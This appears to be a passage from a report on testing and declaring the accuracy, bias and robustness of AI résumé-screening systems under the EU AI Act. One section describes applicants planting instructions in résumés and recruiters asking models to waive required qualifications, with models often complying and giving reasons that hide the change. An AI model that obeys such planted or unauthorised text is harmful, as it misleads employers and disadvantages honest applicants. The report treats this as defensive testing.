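Age has received less attention, but the results are less reassuring. Bone and colleagues had models choose between two candidates and changed the name and graduation year of one of them. All ten post-trained models chose candidates over 45 less often than candidates under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training had increased the penalty in eight of the ten. Kline and colleagues found that US employers were only 0.6 points less likely to contact applicants over 40. Some of the difference may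 arise because the models had to choose between two candidates, while the employers didn't.

*Minimal But Conditional* found a preference in the other direction, for candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of it came from how the researchers had built the résumés. Age is harder to isolate than a name. If a tester moves the graduation date back by 20 years and leaves the work history alone, the older applicant has a 20-year gap. If the tester fills the gap with jobs, the older applicant is better qualified. Neither version changes only age, so a provider should test both and report what it changed in each.

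Gao, Gaebler, Rozado, Bone and their colleagues did not vary applicants' disability status, although the European Commission warns of low rankings for people with disabilities. Names don't signal disability, so a tester has to add something else, such as an award from a disability organisation, a gap for medical treatment or a request for an adjusted interview. These signals convey different information about an applicant, and a model could treat them differently. A single "disability gap" in a declaration would therefore mean little unless the declaration also named the signal used.

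*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* reports that recent models show less bias related to explicit race and gender, but that bias related to education remains significant. Educational background isn't usually a protected characteristic, but it can be a proxy for class or ethnicity.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant who faced it at one had a fair chance of better treatment at another. This may no longer be true if many employers use the same model, or different models that make similar mistakes.

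Bone and colleagues measured how much ten models from ten developers agree. They created 760 pairs of candidates, ten for each of 76 occupations, and made eight versions of one candidate in each pair by varying race, gender and age. Each model compared every version with its competitor 20 times, ten times in each order. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the competitor more than half the time.

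If each model had decided independently, with an even chance of preferring either candidate, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age.

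Much of the agreement is probably justified. Post-training also made the models pay more attention to whether a candidate's skills and past jobs matched the vacancy, and good judges should agree on which candidates are a poor match. Bone and colleagues separated the two effects and found that agreement based on demographics rose much less than agreement based on everything else. The differences between groups are harder to defend, since the eight versions of a candidate had the same skills and job history.

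The experiment also differs from a real labour market. All the models were given the same vacancy and the same competitor, while a real applicant meets different ones at each employer. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and read short structured profiles instead of full résumés. The 17.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many people can't find work because of screening software.

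The mechanism doesn't depend on that number, however. Suppose ten employers each use a screening system with a sensitivity of 80%, and a qualified person applies to all of them. If the systems make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the person is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same system and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in five. In both cases, all ten declarations would list a sensitivity of 80%.

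Impact ratios and paired tests describe one system at a time, so they don't show whether different providers' systems share the same biases. A provider could compare its rejections across its own customers, but it doesn't see the applications that go to its competitors' products. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run the same standardised audit on different firms and measure how far their biases coincide. In the EU, market surveillance authorities would be the obvious candidates to do this, but a provider's declaration doesn't give them the decisions on individual test résumés they would need for the comparison.

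## Robustness: same applicant, different prompt or format

Ideally, the decision would stay the same when an applicant saves her résumé in another layout or the employer adds a paragraph about company culture to the prompt, because neither changes her qualifications. Article 15(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

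Many details can change the model's decision even when the applicant's qualifications stay the same. An employer may reword the instructions, describe the company differently or revise the rubric (the list of criteria the model applies). Applicants choose the layout, the order of the sections, the file format and the dialect they write in. Even with the same application and prompt, results can differ because of randomness in the model's replies or a change of hardware.

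*EU AI Act / Article 15*, a list of evaluations for candidate screening from the testing vendor LatticeFlow, includes a separate test to check that malformed files produce an error message. Without that message, a scanned résumé that comes out as an empty page could get a low score, and the applicant would be rejected for reasons unrelated to her qualifications. The declaration should give the share of test files that the software couldn't read and explain what happens to such applications.

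Changing the language variety of a résumé tests for bias as well as robustness. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, a prejudice that didn't show when the prompt mentioned race openly. A provider that rewrites test résumés in a regional or non-native variety should report how many decisions changed and in which direction.

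### Why borderline applicants change most

Suppose an applicant's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the threshold for advancing is 70. If the applicant advances in a given run with probability p, two runs give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Applicant's average score | Chance of advancing in one run | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
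| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 73 | 84% | 27% |
| 76 | 98% | 4% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

A new layout or a reworded prompt is also most likely to change the decision for applicants who score near the threshold, although it may shift all scores in the same direction. The share of decisions that change therefore depends, as in a paired test, on how many borderline applicants the test includes.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, show how much the cutoff affects whether repeated runs produce the same decision. (They are not the Gao and Jiang who audited 14 models for bias.) They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 191 borderline applications three times each. At a cutoff of 0.75, GPT-5.5 advanced hardly anyone, and only two applications got different decisions across the three runs. At a cutoff of 0.59, the same scores produced different decisions for 15 applications.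 For Opus 4.7, the number rose from five to 14 with a cutoff of 0.575.

### Flip rate, overlap, rank correlation and worst case

In an invented test, a provider tries three wordings of the same instructions on eight applicants, again with a threshold of 70.

| Applicant | Qualified | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| B | yes | 81 | 78 | 76 |
| C | yes | 74 | 68 | 69 |
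| D | yes | 66 | 71 | 63 |
| E | no | 72 | 65 | 67 |
| F | no | 61 | 73 | 58 |
| G | no | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| H | no | 42 | 41 | 40 |

Prompts 1 and 2 each produce a mean score of 66.75 and advance four people, three of them qualified, so sensitivity and specificity are 75% under both. But C and E advance only under prompt 1, and D and F only under prompt 2.

The flip rate from the paired tests works here too, with n applicants and with d and d′ as an applicant's decisions under the two prompts:

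flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[d ≠ d′]

Here it is 4/8, or 50%. The overlap between two shortlists S and S′, which statisticians call the Jaccard index, is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

Only A and B are on both lists, and six people are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

A product that ranks applicants may have no threshold, so its provider can use a rank correlation. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of applicants whom both prompts put in the same order, subtracts the pairs whose order reverses, and divides by the total number of pairs:

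τ = (same order − reversed) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight applicants form 28 pairs. Prompt 2 reverses the order of five of them, so τ is (23 − 5)/28 = 0.64. A τ of 1 would mean the order had not changed.

The last measure is the worst result for a metric M, such as sensitivity, over a stated set of prompts P:

worst case = min M(p), for p in P

| | Flip rate against prompt 1 | Overlap with prompt 1 | τ against prompt 1 | Sensitivity |
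|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.64 | 75% |
| Prompt 3 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Prompt 3 produces the same ranking as prompt 1 but lower scores, so applicants C and E fall below the threshold. Decisions can therefore change even when the rank correlation is perfect. The worst sensitivity across the three prompts is 50%, and the average is 67%.

A provider that tests more than two prompts can also report the share of applicants who don't get the same decision under every prompt, which is 50% in this example. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses such a measure for what it calls "prompt multiplicity", where prompts with similar average accuracy lead to different answers to individual questions.

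### Repeating an identical request

How often a model gives inconsistent answers depends on the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to hiring, in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. Most of the decisions were close because both answers were usually good. The order of the answers also varied at random, which may explain some of the changes.

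Yagubyan calls this 13.6% a flip rate, but it differs from the chance that two runs disagree. If 14% of the verdicts on a question go against the majority, two runs disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). A provider that declares a flip rate should define it.

Much of the randomness comes from a setting called temperature. At 0, the model is supposed to choose the most likely continuation every time. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the chosen temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated judgements five times at temperature 0 with 12 models, and the runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time.

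A temperature of 0 doesn't always make a model's results repeatable, however. Companies that host models process many requests together on different machines, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 essays marks out of 20 at that setting, and only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. Structured questions got almost the same marks every time. An overall rating of a résumé is probably more like an essay mark than a mark for a structured question.

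The essay marks also show that a model can be consistent without being accurate. The model's rankings of the essays correlated with each other at about 0.85 across runs, but with the human ranking at only about 0.1.

Individual scores can change between runs even when the runs correlate highly. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated people's experiences from 11,020 texts three times. The runs correlated at 0.992, but about one text in five got a different score at least once, nearly always by one point. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise found that job-application scores moved by less than a point on average for all nine models tested. A one-point change is small on a scale from 0 to 100, but it can decide who advances on a scale from 1 to 5.

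In Gao and Jiang's experiment, the overlap between the shortlists from two runs at the lower cutoffs was 0.74 to 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.73 to 0.81 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 advanced about 50 applications per run, so roughly four to seven of them differed from one run to the next.

The study also tested a more elaborate procedure, in which one agent represented the employer and another represented the candidate. Over three runs with GPT-5.5, it advanced 150 borderline applications, the same number as the single-call procedure at the lower cutoff. But the overlap between the two procedures' shortlists was only 0.35 to 0.43 across the two models. A vendor that switched procedures could therefore report an unchanged selection rate even though many of the shortlisted applicants were different.

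Averaging several runs reduces random variation. With nine runs, a standard deviation of 3 points falls to 1, and the chance that two results disagree for an applicant who averages 73 drops from 27% to 0.3%. An applicant who averages exactly 70, the cutoff, still has a 50% chance of passing. Averaging also doesn't correct consistent errors in how the model scores an applicant, and every extra run costs money.

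### Changing the résumé's presentation

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a system more repeatable, but its decisions may still depend on trivial details of the résumé. Chen and Xiao tested this with their 102 invented candidates. They rewrote each résumé in four ways: adding redundant phrases, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose in the style of an AI assistant, and imitating text-extraction errors. An automatic check removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications. Small open models then scored every version separately.

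The researchers compared candidates in pairs, with both résumés rewritten in the same way. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons came out differently from the originals. The model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate still changed 29.6% of its results. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper breaks the figure down by type of change:

| Change | Comparisons that came out differently |
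|---|---|
| Errors from text extraction | 47.2% |
| AI-style polish | 40.4% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38.0% |
| Redundant phrases | 25.2% |

These figures overstate the effect on decisions because they count a change from a tie to a one-point lead as a different result, and a fifth of the pairs were candidates of equal standing. The models were also much smaller than the best ones available in 2026. Still, text extraction caused the most changes for Qwen, and a test that feeds clean text to the model would miss those changes. Providers should use PDF and Word files as their test inputs.

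A low flip rate is of little use without good accuracy. The two keyword-matching methods in the same study changed only 4% and 5% of their results, but the rewritten résumés had kept many of the keywords these methods look for, and both were much worse than the best language model at recognising the stronger candidate.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, by Seshadri and colleagues (2025), examined embedding models, the kind that some products use for a first cut. Four of these models ranked résumés against 154 job postings. The researchers then changed the name on a résumé and checked whether it stayed in the top n. Their measure, "exclusion", is the share of the original top n that drops out:

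exclusion = (résumés in the top n that fall below rank n after the change) / n

Replacing the name on a résumé with one that signalled a different race or gender removed 45.75% of the résumés in the top five on average. Replacing it with another name from the same group had a very similar effect, so the 45.75% figure does not by itself show severe discrimination. Replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the top five for one model, Mistral's mistral-embed.

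Much of the models' apparent reaction to race and gender was therefore a reaction to any change at all. The models may still have been biased. With mistral-embed, 63% of the résumés in the top five dropped out when a man's name was changed to a woman's, compared with 28% when a woman's name was changed to a man's. A provider needs to use name changes within the same group as a baseline and compare changes between groups in both directions. Most of these figures come from AI-generated résumés, and the models were less sensitive to changes in a second set collected from the web.

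### Changing the instructions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides striking evidence that a prompt can bring out bias. Karvonen and Marks varied the names on 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in each of the four open models tested.

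The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these gaps favoured Black candidates. Similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

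The gap disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were prompted to reason before answering. It came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) The instruction may put more applicants near the borderline, where a slight preference is enough to change the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

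A recruiter could not have detected the effect of the demographic signal by reading the models' explanations. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the signal, and none of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the open models' internal calculations. They identified the activity patterns associated with race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. This requires access to a model's internals, so a vendor can't use the method on a closed model it rents from another company.

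The experiment used older models and prompts that typically had no detailed job description, so a vendor shouldn't expect the same gaps in its own product. But it shows that a bias test with a simplified prompt can miss a gap that appears in use.

Castleman and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested their original prompt, a version reworded by a language model and a version reworded by a person, and describe the results as similar. With the human version, pairwise correctness was 6 percentage points lower on average than with the original. The results for individual models, here for software engineering jobs, vary more:

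| Model | Better résumé chosen (original / model's rewording / human's rewording) | Correct abstention on equal résumés (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% / 94% / 94% | 98% / 88% / 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% / 97% / 95% | 95% / 72% / 85% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% / 88% / 80% | 90% / 70% / 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% / 84% / 77% | 72% / 79% / 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% / 87% / 69% | 37% / 33% / 89% |

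GPT-5 was equally good at finding the better résumé with all three prompts. Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69% because it abstained far more often with the human version of the prompt. Abstaining more also raised its score on equal résumés from 37% to 89%. A vendor that uses only one of the nine models can't rely on their average.

The two studies are compatible. Castleman and colleagues reworded the same instructions and measured whether the models chose correctly, while Karvonen and Marks added new information and measured gaps between groups. A provider should test both kinds of change.

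Researchers had reported prompt sensitivity in other tasks years earlier. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises several of these studies. In one, even strong models did much worse with their worst prompt, and it was often impossible to predict which prompt that would be. This is a good reason to declare the worst result over a set of prompts.

### Who controls the prompt

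A screening prompt changes with every vacancy, because each has its own job description. Even if the vendor locks the rest of the prompt, its accuracy figures need to cover a range of job descriptions. Many employers will also want to add a company description or their own criteria, and some products may let them rewrite the whole prompt.

A vendor can limit how employers change the prompt and test the allowed changes in advance. It could lock the main instructions and provide length-limited fields for the company description and the criteria. The declaration would then cover every prompt that an employer can create within those limits.

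A vendor can't test every text that employers might enter in the prompt's fields, but it can test a random sample of those that real employers use. If it tests 19, the chance that the next employer's text, drawn from the same source, gives a worse result than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. With 99 texts, it is at most 1 in 100. This guarantee doesn't hold if the vendor picks the texts by hand, or if the new employer is unlike those in the sample.

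Chance also makes the worst of many results look worse than it is. If sensitivity is really 80% for all 19 prompts, and the vendor tests each on a different sample of 200 qualified applicants, the lowest result will typically be about 75%. Using the same applicants for every prompt reduces this problem and lets the vendor calculate flip rates.

If employers can rewrite the prompt freely, the declaration should stop applying when they do. The software can compare the current prompt with the tested versions and mark results from any untested prompt as outside the declaration. Roy and colleagues similarly argue that a change to the model, prompt, type of output, screening rules or user permissions can undermine an earlier decision to use a system.

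A declaration that lapses because the prompt changed does not always require a full retest. The vendor could supply a fixed set of test applications for the employer to run twice through the old prompt and once through the new one. If switching to the new prompt changes far more decisions than rerunning the old one does, the old accuracy figures are no longer reliable, and someone has to test the new prompt against the reference standard.

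That may be the employer's job. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists building an agent to sift CVs as one way an organisation can become a provider.

Individual recruiters can also change the instructions if the product has a chat box. In tests by Roy and colleagues, users who lacked permission to waive a mandatory qualification asked four models to do so and shortlist the candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt had no rules on who could make such changes. Explicit rules cut this to 6%, and clearly marking which text came from the user reduced it to about 1%. A vendor that offers a chat box should include it in its tests or prevent it from affecting the decision.

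### Applicants who try to influence the model

Some applicants plant instructions in their résumés for the model to rate them highly. The AI Act covers this under cybersecurity in Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article also mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

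Roy and colleagues found that three of their four models often followed planted instructions when the prompt offered no protection. Safeguards greatly reduced the problem for some models, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions under a safeguard that had worked for others. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request or planted text reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons had new faults, such as treating a missing qualification as present. A recruiter therefore can't count on those reasons to reveal the manipulation.

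A provider can declare a resistance rate. It takes applications that the system rejects, adds planted text and measures how many the system still rejects:

resistance rate = (still rejected with planted text) / (rejected without it)

If 980 of 1,000 rejected applications are still rejected after text is planted in them, the rate is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 97% to 99%. Some of the other 20 may have advanced because of random variation, so the provider should also rerun the applications without the planted text. Even if all 300 planted-text attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%.

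The rate applies only to the kinds of attempt tested. People who keep adapting their attempts may succeed more often, which Roy and colleagues didn't test. The declaration should give the test date and describe the attempts in general terms, without publishing texts that others could copy.

Safeguards can also harm honest applicants. A security engineer may describe work on this type of attack, and an overcautious system could reject the application or ignore part of it. The provider should run ordinary résumés with and without the safeguard and report how many decisions change.

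## When the applicant pool differs from the test data

If a vendor tests its screening system on applications for payroll jobs in Germany and a hospital in Ireland then uses it to hire nurses, the accuracy figures may no longer hold, even though the model, prompt and threshold are the same. Computer scientists call a difference between the test data and the data a system is used on a distribution shift.

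Applications may look different from those in the test data even though a recruiter would judge them by the same standard (covariate shift). For example, the model may misread the clinical placements and professional registration on a nurse's résumé more often than a payroll accountant's work history. The same kinds of people may also apply in different proportions (label shift). If a job board adds a one-click application button, the share of applicants who are qualified (the base rate) may drop from 20% to 5%.

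The meaning of "qualified" can also change over time or between countries, so that the same application deserves a different decision (concept shift). An employer that switches to new payroll software may start to require experience with it. Japanese employers commonly hire for potential, as *AutoScreen-FW* explains, and their recruiters read open-ended answers for signs of growth potential, motivation and fit with the company. A graduate without experience might therefore qualify for a job in Japan but not for a similar one in Germany. Firms also differ in their standards and often don't publish them, so even a test on Japanese applicants could use the wrong standard for a particular employer.

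These changes often occur together. A new base rate is the easiest to handle, because a deployer can calculate its effect without running a new test.

### Fewer qualified applicants

The running example had 200 qualified people among 1,000 applicants. Suppose the next 1,000 include only 50, while sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
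| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unqualified | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Precision falls from 67% to 30% (40/135), so the recruiter now reviews more than three applications, on average, to find one qualified person. Yet overall accuracy rises from 88% to 89.5%, because the system is better at judging unqualified applicants and there are now more of them. Accuracy would be higher still, at 95%, if the system rejected everyone.

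With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and b for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b))

| Base rate | Share advanced | Precision | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 20% | 24% | 67% | 88% | 80% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% | 89.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% | 89.9% | 99% |

A provider that declares sensitivity and specificity lets each deployer work out the precision for its own pool. The deployer needs to know its base rate for this, and it can estimate that from q, the share of applicants the system advances:

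b = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the system advances 13.5% of applicants, the estimated base rate is 0.035/0.7, or 5%. When few applicants are qualified, a small error in specificity can change this estimate substantially. If specificity is 88% rather than 90%, the same 13.5% implies a base rate of only 2.2%.

### When sensitivity and specificity carry over

The calculation assumes that qualified applicants in the new pool get the same spread of scores as qualified applicants in the test, and likewise for unqualified applicants. If so, sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new pool, but precision, overall accuracy and the share advanced can change.

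The assumption is especially doubtful for unqualified applicants, because people can be unqualified to very different degrees. Suppose 600 of the original 800 are clearly unsuitable and the system rejects 98% of them, while the other 200 narrowly miss the requirements and it rejects 66% of them. That makes 588 + 132 = 720 correct rejections, which is the original specificity of 90%. If all 800 were near misses, specificity would be 66%, and 272 unqualified applicants would advance. Precision would drop to 37%, even with the base rate still at 20%.

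Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026), in *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, measured a much larger effect at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They trained a small model to imitate the scores Gemini 2.0 Flash gives when matching freelancers to projects. On past interactions from the platform, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 27%. Adding random freelancers from unrelated job categories raised specificity to 86% without changing sensitivity. Adding borderline candidates instead lowered sensitivity to 89% and raised specificity only to 36%.

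Gemini's scores served as the reference standard, so these figures measure only agreement with Gemini. Still, a provider could raise specificity from 27% to 86% without changing the model by adding clearly unsuitable applicants to the test. Providers should therefore report specificity separately for near misses and for clearly unsuitable applicants.

### Other occupations and real résumés

Castleman and colleagues got their main results from constructed résumés, mostly for technology jobs. To test whether the results would transfer, they collected ten nurse practitioner job adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed and built résumé pairs in the same way. Pairwise correctness was on average 6 percentage points lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers.

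They also took real résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit, added any required qualifications that were missing, and made stronger and weaker versions. Here pairwise correctness was 9 points lower on average than on the fully constructed résumés. The results for five of the nine models show how little the averages say about any one of them:

| Model | Software engineer, constructed | Nurse practitioner, constructed | Software engineer, real résumés |
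|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 59% | 43% |

Gemma 3 12B dropped from second place to sixth on real résumés, although Castleman and colleagues describe the order of the models as stable. A vendor that had picked it for its results on constructed software résumés would have made a poor choice. Most of the average decline came from models abstaining more often. The samples were small, with only ten real résumés for software engineers. The researchers had also edited and reworded those résumés, so the drop on unedited applications could be larger.

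### Other countries and languages

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score job interviews from India with those from the UK and Ireland. They recorded about 100 job seekers in each group, transcribed the answers and removed names and places. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Indian candidates' median scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling were between 2 and 2.75, while the UK and Ireland group's were between 2.75 and 3.25. A threshold of 3 would have rejected at least half of the Indian candidates on each of these measures. The UK and Ireland group still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability after the researchers adjusted for differences in vocabulary, sentence length and readability.

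When the researchers put different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to signal gender, region and caste, GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. A paired test that changed only the names would therefore have missed the large difference between the two pools.

The difference may not have been an error, however. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience. Automatic transcription may also have been less accurate for Indian accents. Nobody independently assessed how good the candidates were, so the study can't show whether the scores were biased or the interviews were weaker. A provider that finds such a gap needs assessors who know the country's job market to rate the same candidates.

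*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports an experiment in which résumés differed only in the line listing the applicant's languages, and none of the 98 job descriptions had an explicit language requirement. All four models chose the version with a Chinese-associated language most often when comparing it with a neutral résumé. If nearly everyone in the provider's test pool lists the same languages, the test won't reveal this preference, which could affect many decisions in a country where applicants' languages vary.

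Malt's model also performed differently across languages. Sensitivity was between 92% and 96% for project descriptions in all five languages tested, so a vendor that reported only sensitivity could claim steady performance. But specificity was 26% for French, the most common language, 17% for German, and 42% for Dutch, although the test had only 30 Dutch projects. These figures would not show whether Gemini is more lenient in one language than in another.

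A provider can first check for a simpler cause, such as the model misunderstanding the documents. *JobResQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about résumés and job descriptions in several languages. A model that can't answer such questions in German is unlikely to screen German applicants well, but answering them correctly doesn't guarantee that it applies the right standard.

### Applications written with AI

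Applicants' use of AI is changing almost every applicant pool at once. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) summarises research finding that text people write with language models tends to converge in style, even when the models come from different companies. A provider could address a change in style alone by retesting on newer applications. Retesting may not be enough if AI use also weakens the connection between a well-written application and a good applicant, as it may.

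The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers there used to value tailored proposals. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted completion among hired workers.

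In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes proposals. The correlation between how tailored a proposal was and callbacks fell by 52%. Workers whose earlier proposals were less tailored gained the most from the tool. Employers started to rely more on the platform's reputation score, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

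Human employers adapted within weeks, but a screening prompt stays the same until somebody rewrites it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, nine models scored cover letters, and in all nine, similarity to the job advert raised scores more than any of 18 other text features. On Freelancer.com, such similarity had stopped predicting good work. If AI-written applications lowered specificity from 90% to 80% in the original running example, 160 unqualified applicants would advance alongside the 160 qualified ones.

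How much harm this does is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool arrived, though they call that result preliminary. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standardised passages that matter less to recruiters. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make differences in skill clearer under some conditions. Résumés, unlike short proposals, also list jobs and degrees that an employer can verify. A provider has to measure the effect on recent applications rather than assume its size.

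### Do models favour their own writing?

If applicants and employers use the same model, the model may judge its own text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had models rewrite the summary at the top, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

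After adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality, the five larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than human-written ones. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would choose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring rounds for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

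Much of this seems to be a preference for AI-written text in general. When the alternative came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own.

Castleman and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model's own text. In each of their pairs, the same model had written both résumés, so they could test whether Claude judges Claude's résumés more accurately than Gemini's, but not whether it would favour a Claude résumé over one by Gemini or a person. This may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Xu and colleagues.

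*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* tested this more directly, using cover letters that 11 models wrote for the same candidates. When the nine evaluators saw only the letter, the model that wrote it raised or lowered the score by as much as half a point on average, on a 10-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. The evaluator that most preferred its own letters then favored them by 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference.

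People can still lose a place because of small differences. In the worst combination, 25 stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop, and 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The choice of writing model pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25, and ordinary variation in scores pushed out about two more.

The effect in Xu's experiment may be much larger partly because the models saw only a short summary and had to pick a winner. But the cover-letter study included no human-written letters, so it can't rule out a large penalty for people who write without AI.

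A provider can test for this by polishing real applications with several common writing tools. Each rewrite needs an automatic check for changed qualifications, like the one Chen and Xiao used. To find out who gains, the provider should polish one applicant's résumé at a time, leave the competitors' résumés unchanged, and count the decisions that change in each direction.

Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by instructing the models to ignore who or what had written the text. Llama 3.3 70B's bias fell from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61. When two very small models voted alongside the main one, the bias was 30 points or below for both Llama and GPT-4o. Since the small models can outvote the large one, a provider that copies this method should check that the system still picks the better candidate.

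### Stating where the figures apply

A provider that sells to many kinds of employer should report results by occupation, language and seniority. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 qualified applicants for each combination. Ten occupations, three languages and two levels of seniority make 60 combinations, which would require nearly 15,000 qualified applicants. Most providers won't have that many, so they should test the combinations they sell for most often and mark the others as untested. Using the overall average for untested combinations would hide the differences the breakdown is meant to show.

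The declaration should also set limits on the applicant pool beyond which none of its figures apply. For example, it could cover payroll and accounting jobs, applications in German or English, and base rates from 5% to 40%. The software can check the occupation and language automatically. It can also monitor the share of applicants who advance, which should be between 13.5% and 38% for these base rates if sensitivity and specificity match their declared values. A share outside those limits in a large pool means that the base rate is out of range or that sensitivity or specificity has changed. A share within them doesn't prove that the system is performing as declared, because errors can cancel out.

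If a new applicant pool contains the same groups as the test data but in different proportions, the provider can adjust the overall figures by reweighting the results for each group. Suppose sensitivity is 85% for office jobs and 65% for care jobs, and 70% of the qualified applicants in the test applied for office jobs and 30% for care jobs. Overall sensitivity is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 65 = 79%. For an employer with 30% office and 70% care applicants among those qualified, it is 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 65 = 71%.

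Reweighting can't supply results for a group that was missing from the test, and it works poorly for a group that was nearly missing. With weights w for the test applicants, the effective sample size is

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

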